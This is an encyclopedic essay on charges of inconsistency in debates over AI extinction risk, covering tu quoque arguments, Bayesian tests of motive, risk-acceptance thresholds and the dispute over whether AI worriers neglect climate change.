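# Charges of inconsistency in debates over AI risk: "you ignore climate change" and "you would refuse these odds anywhere else"

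## What a charge of inconsistency claims, and when it is a fallacy

To charge someone with inconsistency is to answer their claim by saying that it conflicts with something else they believe, do or would do. Both sides make such charges in the argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. AI worriers think that extinction, or a catastrophe of similar size, is a serious possibility, and AI skeptics disagree. People in both camps often state their p(doom), which is their credence (how probable they take a claim to be, from 0 to 1) that AI will cause such an outcome. The exact event and the period vary by speaker, so two people with the same p(doom) may be estimating different things.

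People who worry about AI are sometimes accused of ignoring other dangers that are at least as serious. This is the selective-neglect charge. For example, if a computer scientist tells a newspaper that AI might kill everyone, a reader might reply that the scientist has never mentioned climate change. Skeptics face the comparable-odds charge, that they tolerate a probability of disaster from AI that they would refuse from any other source. In a letter to The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), Kim Johnston asked readers whether they would take a flight with a 10%-plus chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard.

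A tu quoque (Latin for "you too") is a reply that points to an inconsistency in the speaker instead of answering what the speaker said. Whataboutism is answering a claim about one problem by asking about another. A subjunctive tu quoque points to an inconsistency the speaker would show if some fact were different, as in "you would never accept this from an airline". The selective-neglect charge is usually both a tu quoque and whataboutism. The comparable-odds charge is subjunctive, since nobody has actually offered the skeptic a flight at those odds. A related complaint is that someone applies a double standard of proof, demanding stronger evidence for one claim than for another of the same kind and stakes.

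### The textbook verdict

Logic textbooks list tu quoque among the informal fallacies, arguments that fail because of their content or use rather than their logical form. In the stock example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, a neighbor advises you to exercise regularly, and you reject the advice because she never exercises. That is a mistake because the value of the advice does not depend wholly on her integrity. The encyclopedia classifies tu quoque as a form of ad hominem (Latin for "to the person"), the family of arguments in which someone brings up something bad about a speaker to defeat the speaker's view.

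The philosopher Scott Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, describes the fallacious form of the charge. A person recommends a plan because of some fact but does not follow the plan, and a critic concludes that the fact is false or the plan is not worth following. This conclusion does not follow in the case of AI, because whether an AI system could escape human control depends on the system and the people running it, not on whether the person who raised the risk also worries about climate change.

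*Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper on appeals to other people's wrongs, points out that a charge of inconsistency made in reply to advice also tries to derive a norm from a fact about somebody's conduct. The person giving the advice can simply answer that they are doing wrong as well.

Even a real contradiction between two statements doesn't show which one is wrong. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, counts five ways to resolve it: reject either statement and keep the other, reject either and leave the other open, or reject both. A critic who says "you worry about AI but not about climate change" usually wants the worrier to stop worrying about AI, but worrying about climate change as well would also remove the inconsistency. Lumer therefore treats a tu quoque as a fair request that the speaker resolve the inconsistency, but as a bad argument for any particular way of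 resolving it.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock thinks the textbooks have invented this fallacy, because in real life people who accuse their critics of inconsistency rarely conclude that the critics are therefore wrong. In one of his examples, a Newfoundlander writes that he is irritated by opponents of the seal hunt who still buy pork chops, although, he says, the approved way of killing pigs is much less humane. He does not infer that the hunt is right. He is explaining his irritation and challenging the critics to account for the inconsistency, and Hitchcock considers that challenge legitimate.

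That seems right about the seal letter, but it is less reassuring about a live debate, where a reply can end discussion of a subject without anyone drawing a conclusion. If the discussion moves from AI to carbon emissions, the claim about AI goes unanswered. O'Connell (2020) identifies this fault in *Whataboutery*, arguing that to the extent the "what about" reply is a fallacy, it is a red herring.

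### Hypocrisy as evidence about the speaker

Aikin's main exception to the textbook verdict starts from a father who tells his son not to smoke, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive, and a son who answers that the father smokes too. The answer is irrelevant to the health effects of smoking, but it may be relevant to whether the son should take his father's word for them. If actions are better evidence of belief than words, the father's smoking counts against his sincerity. He may not believe what he is telling his son, and a person who does not believe his own advice is a poor authority.

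Aikin then hedges this with conditions, and each condition has its own little scene.

- The two cases must be similar. A child sent to bed at 7:30 protests that Daddy stays up later. From where the child stands this is a reasonable complaint, but small children need more sleep than adults, so there is no double standard.
- The lapse must be a habit. A moral vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs at the world's greatest barbecue was weak, and may still mean every word.
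- The conduct must be recent, and the speaker's own mature choice. It is no use telling an atheist that he was an altar boy thirty years ago.

In disputes about AI, whether a charge of inconsistency holds depends mostly on the similarity condition. Someone who warns about AI but says nothing about climate change has a double standard only if the two dangers are alike in the respect that led them to speak up. If they spoke up because AI might kill every human being, they and their critic have to compare the chances of each danger doing so before either can say whether there is a double standard.

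Aikin uses a different example for complaints about a speaker's competence rather than sincerity. This father, who drinks too much and chases women, also warns his son about smoking. His conduct contradicts nothing he has said, but the son complains that a man with this record is no authority on how to live. Aikin accepts the complaint when the failings and the advice belong to the same area. He doubts that it works against William Bennett, who was known for publicly defending the virtues and turned out to gamble heavily. Bennett had been criticizing dishonesty, disloyalty and cowardice, which are rather different from playing high-stakes poker.

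Matthews gives a clearer example in *Attacking authority*. An Australian television interviewer let a marketing executive explain for ten minutes how effectively advertising changes behavior, moved on to neutral matters, and then asked whether advertisers shared the blame for teenage smoking. The executive denied any real link. Because he had appeared as the expert, viewers had little to go on except his word, and his statements now conflicted. Matthews concludes that they were entitled to suspend their trust until he resolved the conflict. But Matthews adds that an addict who argues against his own habit is weak-willed, not a hypocrite, and may know the subject better than anyone.

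Aikin's last exception concerns whether anyone could follow the advice. Al Gore calls for action on global warming but travels by plane. If a man with his motives and means cannot live by the proposal, it may be too demanding. Aikin grants that this is relevant but turns it against the critic, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". Gore flies because governments and industry have built so few alternatives, which is what he was complaining about. Aikin compares him to a passenger in a train robbery who says that everybody should rush the gunman. This works if everybody does it, but a passenger who tries it alone gets shot, so he is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat.

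All this applies when we take someone's word for something. In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) asks what happens once the speaker has given reasons. An argument is meant to spare the listener from having to rely on the speaker, and a speaker's bad character cannot make a valid argument invalid. But listeners seldom check everything. They rely on the speaker to have looked for contrary evidence and not hidden it, so sincerity, competence and fairness still matter to some extent. Aikin also warns that people find attacks on character relevant against opponents but not against friends, and he advises avoiding such attacks if there is another way to get at the evidence.

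### Inconsistencies that would appear if the facts were different

Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011) introduced the subjunctive form in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*. Their basic schema has three premises: in your present situation you say one thing, in another situation you would say the opposite, and the other situation is the better one to judge from. The conclusion is that you are wrong, or at least that you have no good grounds for what you now say.

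Whether the argument is a fallacy depends almost entirely on its premise about which situation is better for judging the question. An opponent of the death penalty might be told, "If a killer had taken your child, you would change your mind." That may be true, but a grieving parent is badly placed to judge a proportionate punishment, so the premise is false and the argument is a fallacy. A Tennessee Titans fan who thinks the press has been unfair in calling the team dirty might be asked whether they would think so if they weren't a fan. Here the imagined situation is the better one, because loyalty distorts what people see. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which Dartmouth and Princeton supporters gave opposite accounts of the same football game.

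Two more examples from Anderson and colleagues show how this form of argument can be relevant. In the first, the argument is that commentators who favor harsh automatic punishments in schools would soften if they knew what the pupils' lives were like, which is knowledge they lack. In the second, it is that several-times-divorced pundits who oppose gay marriage in the name of traditional marriage would drop the principle if the law applied it to them. They apply a rule to other people and exempt themselves. Anderson and colleagues test such arguments by asking whether the change of circumstance would improve a person's judgment or distort it.

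Lumer, who wrote the reply to their paper, accepts the new category and rejects the claim that it yields good arguments. He makes three points against it:

1. The "you would" premise is risky. The person addressed can just deny it, and knows their own mind better than the critic does.
2. No situation guarantees a right answer on a moral or political question. Anderson and colleagues themselves treat strong feeling as a distortion in the death penalty case and as a requirement in the schools case.
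3. Retreating to "people in that situation are right more often" does not help, because to establish it you would already need to know the right answers.

His advice is to read the subjunctive tu quoque as an invitation to reconsider a hasty judgment.

Only part of this carries over to AI. The point about denial has little force against the airline version, since hardly anyone will claim that they would board. The point about needing the right answers first seems too strong. If two sets of fans see opposite things in the same game, as in the football study, loyalty is affecting what they see, and we can know that without settling which team fouled more. The point that no situation guarantees a right answer still holds. Picturing yourself at the gate with a ticket may correct for how abstract a p(doom) feels, or it may bring in a fear that belongs to planes, and the subjunctive form gives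 no way to tell which.

### Suspicion, and the case nobody mentioned

Some critics would not be satisfied by an admission of inconsistency. *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia, 2020) discusses a scene from the television drama *The Good Wife* in which a wedding planner refuses to serve a gay couple because her religion condemns their conduct. Questioned by a lawyer, she agrees that Jesus never condemned homosexuality, that he condemned divorce three or four times, and that she planned two weddings for divorced people in the past year. Suppose she then said that those two weddings were a mistake and that she would ask about divorces from now on. She would be consistent, but the lawyer would be no happier, because the lawyer suspects that religion was never her real reason.

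On Barceló Aspeitia's account, then, the charge voices a suspicion that the stated reasons are not the real ones. It does not have to allege lying, since people can be ignorant of their own motives. It also needs less evidence than a belief would, because its purpose is to start an inquiry. But it needs some. Where the suspicion has grounds the charge is a legitimate request to come clean, and where it has none the charge is a distraction or worse. He keeps the word "whataboutism" for the groundless ones. (The wider definition given earlier leaves open whether the move is fair.)

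Someone worried about AI can therefore find out what a critic wants by replying, "You are right, I should talk about climate change too." That answers the objection if the critic only wanted consistency. A critic who still objects suspects something else, perhaps that talk of extinction serves the speaker's employer, and should say so and give reasons.

Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, point out that some "what about" replies claim that an argument has left out something that matters, without accusing anyone of anything. They borrow a case in which you carry Tiny Tim out of a burning building. You did well, unless Tiny Tom was lying next to him and you could have carried both. A reason for doing one thing is a reason for doing it rather than something else, so an alternative that nobody mentioned can undermine the reason. Similarly, when one member of a couple proposes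 buying a dishwasher, the other can reasonably ask about the price, the heat and the installation.

Such questions can go wrong in two ways. The questioner can pile up trivial doubts about a dishwasher, such as the noise, the water, the residue on the glasses and the lost pleasure of drying dishes together, until their number makes the proposal look weak. The questioner can also raise an irrelevant case. If one neighbor asks motorists to look out for cyclists, another might bring up cyclists who ride on the sidewalk, which has no bearing on whether drivers should look. Casey and Aikin make a related point about someone who answers criticism of one country's treatment of gay people by asking about American killings abroad. That reply assumes that moral criticism consists of ranking evils, but nobody could rank them without first examining each on its own.

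"What about climate change?" can be a good question of this sort, whether or not anyone is being a hypocrite. If money is short, a case for spending it on AI risk has to explain why it shouldn't go to cutting emissions instead.

### What an inconsistency can damage

A charge of inconsistency may challenge the truth of a claim, the speaker's sincerity or competence, or the principle the speaker relies on. People who make such charges rarely say which one they mean, and a successful challenge to one is often mistaken for a successful challenge to another.

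A charge of inconsistency cannot show whether a claim is true or false, with one small exception. *Tu Quoque?* notes that if I make a claim about all human beings and I am a counterexample, my own case refutes me. For example, "Nobody who takes extinction seriously works at an AI company" is false if the speaker takes it seriously and works at one. Claims about what AI will do are not claims about all human beings, so the exception does not apply to them.

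Under Aikin's conditions, a charge of inconsistency can count against a speaker's sincerity or competence, and damage to either makes their word less valuable as evidence. How much this matters depends on how far the listener was relying on the speaker's word. A bare p(doom) of 10% is testimony that the listener cannot check directly, so they should give it less weight if the speaker turns out to be insincere or incompetent. Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* favors a Bayesian approach, which treats arguments as evidence for updating credences, partly because it can take a source's reliability into account. An argument with its premises written out loses much less when the speaker is discredited. Even for bare testimony, discrediting the speaker only returns the listener to their earlier view and does not support the opposite one.

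Of the four, the principle is the most open to challenge. The classic example, which Hitchcock discusses, is in Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* of 1826. Critics accuse a sportsman of barbarity for killing harmless hares and trout for fun, and he asks them why they eat meat. They have relied on something like "it is barbarous to kill harmless animals". If that is the principle, eating meat is inconsistent with it, so they must give up the principle, give up meat, or find a relevant difference between killing for food and killing for fun. The logician Augustus De Morgan later used this difference to argue that the cases were not parallel. The sportsman's reply shows that the critics don't live by their principle as stated, but it doesn't show that hunting is acceptable.

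This applies to people on both sides of the AI debate. Someone worried about AI who says that anything that might end humanity deserves priority, but who takes no interest in nuclear war, has to narrow the principle (for example, to dangers above a certain probability) or take an interest in nuclear war too. A skeptic who says that society should not restrict a technology before anyone has observed the harm, but who supports safety testing for new reactors, has to explain what makes reactors different. Either response changes what the speaker can go on to argue, though it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

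### When an inconsistency is evidence of motive

Barceló Aspeitia's condition was that the suspicion must have grounds. The suspicion in debates about AI is commonly one of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by what a person wants to be true and not by the evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strong the grounds are. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write it in the form that doctors use for test results:

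posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is a person's credence in a hypothesis before seeing a given piece of evidence. The odds for a probability p are p divided by 1 − p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

In an invented example, a critic begins with a credence of 0.3 that someone who worries about AI is engaged in motivated reasoning. The worrier never mentions climate change. If the worrier's reasoning is motivated, the probability of this silence is 0.6. If the worrier merely rates the risk of extinction from climate change as low, the probability is 0.5, since a person with that view has little reason to bring it up. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, by 1.2 gives odds of about 0.51, so the critic's credence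 rises to about 0.34.

The critic's probability has risen only from 0.30 to 0.34. If the worrier had brought up climate change, it would have fallen to about 0.26 on the same numbers. Observing the same silence in more interviews doesn't help much either. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 for each of ten interviews would raise the probability to about 0.73, but that calculation assumes the interviews are independent. A person who had no reason to mention climate change in the first interview probably had none in the other nine.

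Silence is stronger evidence of motive when the innocent explanation for it is ruled out. Suppose the worrier had said publicly that climate change is as likely as AI to end humanity. Rating the climate risk low could then no longer explain the silence. If an unmotivated person with that belief would stay silent with a probability of only 0.1, and a motivated person with a probability of 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 6. A critic who starts with a probability of 0.3 that the worrier is motivated should then raise it to 0.72. With that prior, the ratio has to exceed about 2.3 before motive becomes the more likely explanation.

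The same calculation applies to the skeptic. Suppose the skeptic would refuse the airline ticket but is content for AI development to continue, and the critic again starts with a probability of 0.3, this time that the skeptic is protecting shares rather than stating a sincere view. A skeptic with shares to protect would behave this way with a probability of perhaps 0.95, and one who sincerely puts p(doom) at one in a million would do so with a probability of perhaps 0.9. The critic's probability then rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

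But the low estimate could itself be the product of motive. People who have talked themselves into thinking that AI is harmless, or that climate change is no threat to survival, will act consistently with that estimate, so checking for inconsistency won't reveal the motive. Detecting it requires evidence about how they arrived at the estimate, which is the kind of evidence that experiments on motivated reasoning try to gather.

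### Refusing a probability in one place and accepting it in another

The comparable-odds charge assumes that a probability of disaster which is too high in one setting is too high in all of them. The simplest rule for accepting a risk shows why it need not be. Let p be the probability of disaster, B the benefit if all goes well, and L the loss if it does not, both in the same units and both compared with declining the risk. Taking the risk is worth it on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

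(1 − p) × B > p × L

Rearranged, this says to accept when p is below B/(B + L).

Medical researchers know the same threshold, although it is not widely used outside teaching. Nixon and colleagues take it from Pauker and Kassirer's work of almost fifty years ago. Under this rule, a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1), where r is how many times worse it is to leave a sick person untreated than to treat a healthy one. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treatment and H is its net harm. The medical probability is that the patient needs treatment, whereas p above is the probability that things go badly, so the medical threshold has to be subtracted from 1 to compare the two. This gives B/(B + H), which is the same rule with H in place of L.

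In one invented case, an operation would cure a bad knee, and a failed operation would be nine times as bad as the cure is good. Then L = 9B and the threshold is B/(10B), or 10%. In another, a shortcut across a frozen lake would save ten minutes, and drowning is 10,000 times as bad as saving ten minutes is good. Then L = 10,000B and the threshold is 1/10,001, about 0.01%. If the chance of disaster is 1% in both cases, someone should have the operation and walk around the lake, and it is consistent to accept the 1% risk in one case and refuse it in the other because both decisions follow the same rule.

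Nixon and colleagues give a hospital example that works the same way. A healthy 40-year-old woman comes in with chest pain, and a routine test finds bacteria in her urine. She has no symptoms of infection and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if under-treating were about 16 times as harmful as over-treating. Nixon and colleagues judge that it is not, and would wait. If missing a case of some other disease were a hundred times as harmful as treating unnecessarily, the same 6% would be ample reason to treat.

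So "you would refuse these odds anywhere else" shows an inconsistency only if the person accepts the odds and the ratio of loss to benefit is about the same in both cases. A skeptic whose p(doom) is one in a million does not accept the 10% figure. That skeptic and the letter writer disagree about the probability, but they could be applying the same threshold.

The rule does constrain people who accept a high probability of extinction. Someone who accepts a 10% chance and still wants to go ahead must hold that extinction is at most nine times as bad as success would be good. They must also say whose benefit and loss they are counting, because a developer who receives B while everyone shares L can pass the test when counting only their own benefit and loss, yet fail it badly when counting everyone else's.

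## The charge that people who worry about AI ignore climate change

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. In an interview that May he compared AI with climate change, and Reuters reported the comparison under the headline *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*. His full remark was milder. He first said that he wouldn't like to devalue climate change or tell people not to worry about it, and he called it a huge risk. Then he said of AI, "I think this might end up being more urgent." He explained that if people stop burning carbon, things will eventually be okay, whereas with AI it isn't at all clear what anyone should do.

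Three days later, Daniel (2023) quoted the same words in the Fortune article *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, introducing them by saying that even climate change doesn't compare to AI. "More urgent" and "bigger" are different claims. A burst pipe is more urgent than a rotting roof, but it may cost far less to fix. Someone who knew only the headline could reasonably think that Hinton had dismissed climate change. The charge of selective neglect fails against what he actually said, because he brought up climate change himself and called the danger huge, though a critic can still dispute his ranking.

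Hinton's reason for the ranking is also open to dispute. A known remedy is normally a reason to work on a problem, because the effort is less likely to be wasted. His point makes most sense as advice to researchers, who already know that burning less carbon would help but still have to discover how to keep control of very capable AI. The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026) draws the same contrast in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, calling climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge, and adds that only the failure of will responds to pressure. On that view, campaigners might do more good on climate and scientists more good on AI. Hopkins had said a few days earlier that AI was the bigger priority, then decided that this was too broad. "Just stop burning carbon" is also easier to recommend than to do. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben reported in *Switch to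 the Sun* (2026) that the United Nations climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, collapsed in November 2026 without an agreed text.

### The statement that left climate change out

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of others. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war", and they do not mention climate change.

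Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger on learning and technology, wrote that the extinction risk from climate change was "notable in its absence", and he suspected that publicity was a motive. In July 2023 four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, argued in the magazine *Noema* that making AI extinction a global priority would probably distract people from more pressing matters. They listed climate change first, followed by nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Their prediction about attention needs its own evidence, and it could be true even if every signatory cared deeply about the climate.

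In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, critics make a different complaint, that AI's consumption of resources contributes to climate damage. This is a fair objection to a signatory who runs an AI company. It is much weaker against a signatory who wants the companies to slow down, since slower growth in AI would also mean slower growth in its electricity use.

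The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives no reason for the statement's omission of climate change. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the public was not paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19, which is an argument for preparing early. He also said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, which is a precedent for doing so again. Climate change fits neither lesson very well, because the public has known about it for decades and cooperation on it has been patchy. That may be why it was left out, but this is only an inference.

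Supporters who discussed the statement online had their own guesses about why it left out climate change. Some thought climate change was a poor parallel because it is too gradual and too many people cause it. Others thought the omission was tactical. They argued that in American politics, a comparison with climate change would have offended people on the left, who would hear it as belittling the climate, and put off people on the right, who would conclude that AI risk was just as political. At least one supporter thought leaving climate change out was the greater mistake, because readers would take that as a political signal too.

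The omission is weak evidence of neglect. "Such as" introduces examples, and a person can give two examples of a serious risk without denying that there are others. The list of signatories is also evidence against the charge, because it includes McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change for most of his career, and Alan Robock, a professor of climate science at Rutgers University.

Many members of the public made the comparison to give their own estimate of the danger, without accusing anybody. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked a sample of people whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% (about 11% of the whole sample) said that other priorities mattered more. Younger opponents gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%). Climate change was mentioned particularly often as one of these priorities. One respondent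 wrote that changes in the environment would make us extinct "way way sooner" than AI could, and another called climate change the closer problem.

Rethink Priorities also points out that people may read "alongside" to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs somewhere on a list of risks. Someone who rejects the statement on the strictest reading might still support doing something about AI.

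### Ranking dangers by the chance of extinction

People who worry about AI usually reply that they rank dangers by the risk of human extinction. They accept that climate change will do enormous harm but think it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of several causes. He gave about 1 in 1,000 for climate change, about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia. His figures for climate change and AI therefore both include outcomes in which people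 survive.

Ord says each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. If his AI estimate were three times too high and his climate estimate three times too low, the correct figures would be 1 in 30 and 3 in 1,000, and AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Ord allows for the efforts he expects people to make, so his climate number is low partly because he expects a response to climate change. The number is therefore not a reason to cancel that response. He also treats some dangers as risk factors, which raise the chance of other catastrophes without causing an existential one directly. For example, a hotter world with more hunger and migration might be more likely to fight a nuclear war. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change leaves out such indirect effects.

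In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how the main risks had changed, but he didn't give a new table of odds. He thought the climate risk had fallen, because the highest emissions paths looked less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. He thought the nuclear risk had risen. On AI, he described some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it. If he is right about the climate, the gap his critics object to has probably widened since 2020.

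The usual argument for ranking risks by extinction is that extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later, so the death of all eight billion people would be far worse than the death of nearly all of them. Many people don't find this persuasive, or give it little weight beside the suffering of people now alive. They might prefer to rank risks by expected deaths this century, the number of deaths in each outcome multiplied by its probability.

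The choice of rule matters less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that climate change will kill 100 million people this century. An AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would cause the same number of expected deaths if its probability were 1.25%. Take Ord's climate estimate of 0.1% as given and, for simplicity, treat every existential catastrophe as extinction.

| Probability of extinction from AI this century | Expected deaths from AI | First priority by chance of extinction | First priority by expected deaths |
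|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | AI | AI |
| 0.5% | 40 million | AI | climate change |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | climate change | climate change |

Under either rule, AI comes first for someone who shares Ord's view of it, and climate change comes first for a skeptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The rules give different rankings only for estimates between 0.1% and 1.25%. A higher climate toll would widen that range, but the toll would have to reach 800 million deaths to match a 10% chance of extinction.

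The worriers' reply does answer the charge of inconsistency, because a person who thinks AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to end humanity can consistently talk mostly about AI. The dispute is then entirely about the estimates. The reply gives a skeptic no reason to accept the figure of 1 in 10, which is one philosopher's considered judgment rather than a measured frequency, and forecasters who have tried to estimate the same risk disagree widely.

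Some critics dispute the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent apocalypse from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) spurious. They consider the reckless expansion of computing in the race to build AGI a bigger threat. If they are right about the probability, people who worry about AI have their priorities wrong, whether or not they are also hypocrites. A critic can also argue that the climate risk is higher, as Downes did by treating climate change as a live extinction risk. But without lowering the AI estimate, the critic would have to raise Ord's climate estimate a hundredfold to reverse his ranking.

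### Neglectedness

Many people who worry about AI give a second reason, neglectedness, which is how little people already spend on a problem. They argue that a million dollars usually does more good when little has already been spent, because the first donors can fund the best opportunities.

Climate change receives far more funding than AI safety. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group that tracks climate finance, counted about $1.9 trillion worldwide in 2023. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went to preventing catastrophes from AI in 2020. Spending on AI safety has grown a lot since then, and a current total depends on how much of the AI companies' own work one counts. Even if it had grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, climate finance would still be about 380 times as large.

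The two totals don't measure quite the same thing, however. Much of the climate money is ordinary investment, such as a utility building a solar farm it expects to profit from, or a household buying an electric car. Nobody can earn that kind of return by preventing human extinction. Comparing only charitable and public money would show a smaller gap, though surely still a wide one.

Problems also differ in how much money they need. Replacing the world's energy system costs trillions, so climate work can be badly underfunded even with a budget that would be absurd for a research field of a few thousand people. A large budget shows that a problem has other people's attention, but not that the next dollar would be wasted. After the collapse in Antalya, a climate campaigner could fairly say that the effort is failing despite its size.

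Neglectedness is nonetheless a decent answer to one version of the charge. An AI researcher who is asked why they never work on climate change can consistently reply that far more people already do. Neglectedness also explains why they might not mention climate change in interviews, since someone who thinks the public has already heard about one danger will naturally spend their time on the other. But this answer persuades only listeners who already think the risk from AI is substantial. Society spends very little on many dangers because they are unlikely, and a skeptic thinks AI extinction is one of them.

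### Whether AI gets an easier standard of proof

A researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a wave of warnings, and by that autumn critics were making a different complaint, that people who worry about AI ignore climate change. Margi Prideaux's essay *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (2026) describes a monthly neighborhood gathering where a few people were trying to reach acquaintances in Nepal after devastating floods. Across the room, others stood around a phone, alarmed by a meme about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

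Prideaux traces the 10% to press reports of a survey of 272 AI experts, and she shows that the reports were wrong. The researchers had asked about the likelihood of "catastrophic outcomes" over about five years, not about extinction, and for many categories of AI risk the experts put it at 10% or more. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, so an AI-assisted cyberattack that cost banks $101 billion would qualify even if it killed nobody.

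After this correction, anyone who ranks dangers by the chance of extinction cannot use the survey as support. Prideaux still says plainly that there is a risk, and she mentions an older study in which some experts gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, either within a hundred years or with no time limit. The survey may not have been the meme's only source. McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, quotes a senior Anthropic scientist who had posted a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade and did mean the death of all humans, though this is one insider's opinion rather than a finding about 272 experts.

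Her main complaint is that for decades people demanded ever more proof from climate scientists before treating their concerns as credible. Now, she writes, everyone seems to have accepted expert guesses about AI almost without question, while people still treat equal or greater harm from climate change as open to debate. She cites climate-related losses already in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of the ways climate change kills people.

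In a 2014 post, *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander called this kind of double standard an "isolated demand for rigor". He illustrates it with an example borrowed from the philosopher John Perry, based on Heraclitus's teaching that nobody steps into the same river twice. A thief argues that if nothing stays the same from day to day, the ox in your field is not the ox you bought, so he may as well take it. The principle might be good philosophy, but the thief applies it selectively, since he still expects his own oxen to be his the next morning.

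Prideaux seems to be right that the word "catastrophic" is applied by different standards to AI and climate change. Anyone who thinks a $100 billion loss from AI would be a catastrophe ought to say the same of climate losses that are already larger. At the annual rate she cites, deaths would take a little over ten years to reach a million, which is longer than the survey's window, but her figure covers only one pathway. A defender of the survey could reply that it concerned single events, while climate losses are spread over thousands of floods, fires and heatwaves. That difference matters to whether civilization could recover between disasters, though it is harder to see why it should matter to the people who lost their homes.

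The case for inconsistency is weaker when it comes to standards of proof, because the two claims are of different kinds. Researchers can use records of what has happened to estimate the deaths that climate change is already causing. The claim that AI might kill everyone is a forecast, and nobody could ever have a record of that event. It is fairer to compare it with the forecast that climate change might end civilization, which also depends on scenarios and judgment. Ord, for example, used the same method for both dangers and reached a low probability for climate change and a high one for AI. A critic can say that his numbers are wrong, but not that he demanded proof from climate scientists and took AI risk on trust.

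A double standard also requires the same people to apply both standards. The politicians and companies who spent decades asking climate scientists for more proof are mostly not the people who were huddled around that phone. A commentator who dismisses climate models as speculation and repeats the 10% figure as fact would be guilty of what Prideaux describes, but "everyone" is too broad. And if the test is how societies act on a claim, climate science has had the better reception. It has led to an international treaty process and trillions of dollars of investment, while warnings about AI have so far received a great deal of attention but much less action.

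The same test applies to AI skeptics. Some of them accept projections of the climate in 2100 but won't take AI extinction seriously until someone shows them a case of it. That would also look like an isolated demand for rigor if they had no grounds for trusting climate projections more, but they have strong ones. The physics is well understood, and scientists have been able to compare decades of earlier projections with the temperatures that followed. Nothing comparable exists for AI takeover, which is a good reason to be less sure of any estimate of that risk, including a very low one.

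### The same charge in reverse

Other critics think climate change is the risk that gets more favorable treatment. A guest post from December 2026, Watts Up With That?'s *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), also asks in its full title why governments play down the risk of AI. Its author, credited only as "Guest Blogger", argues that governments depart from the scientific assessments in whichever direction suits their national interests, toward alarm on climate and dismissal on AI.

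Watts Up With That? is a climate-skeptic site whose reference pages list the effects of warming on wildfires, crops and coral reefs under "Claimed Dangers". Its readers would therefore expect to resolve the inconsistency by worrying less about the climate, though the charge doesn't require that. The site has no settled position on AI. Six weeks earlier another guest post there, *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare is driven by a charity movement* (2026), had called it crazy to fund a push for global governance of AI. That post would be a poor basis for a tu quoque against the site, because a site that publishes guests doesn't have to agree with all of them.

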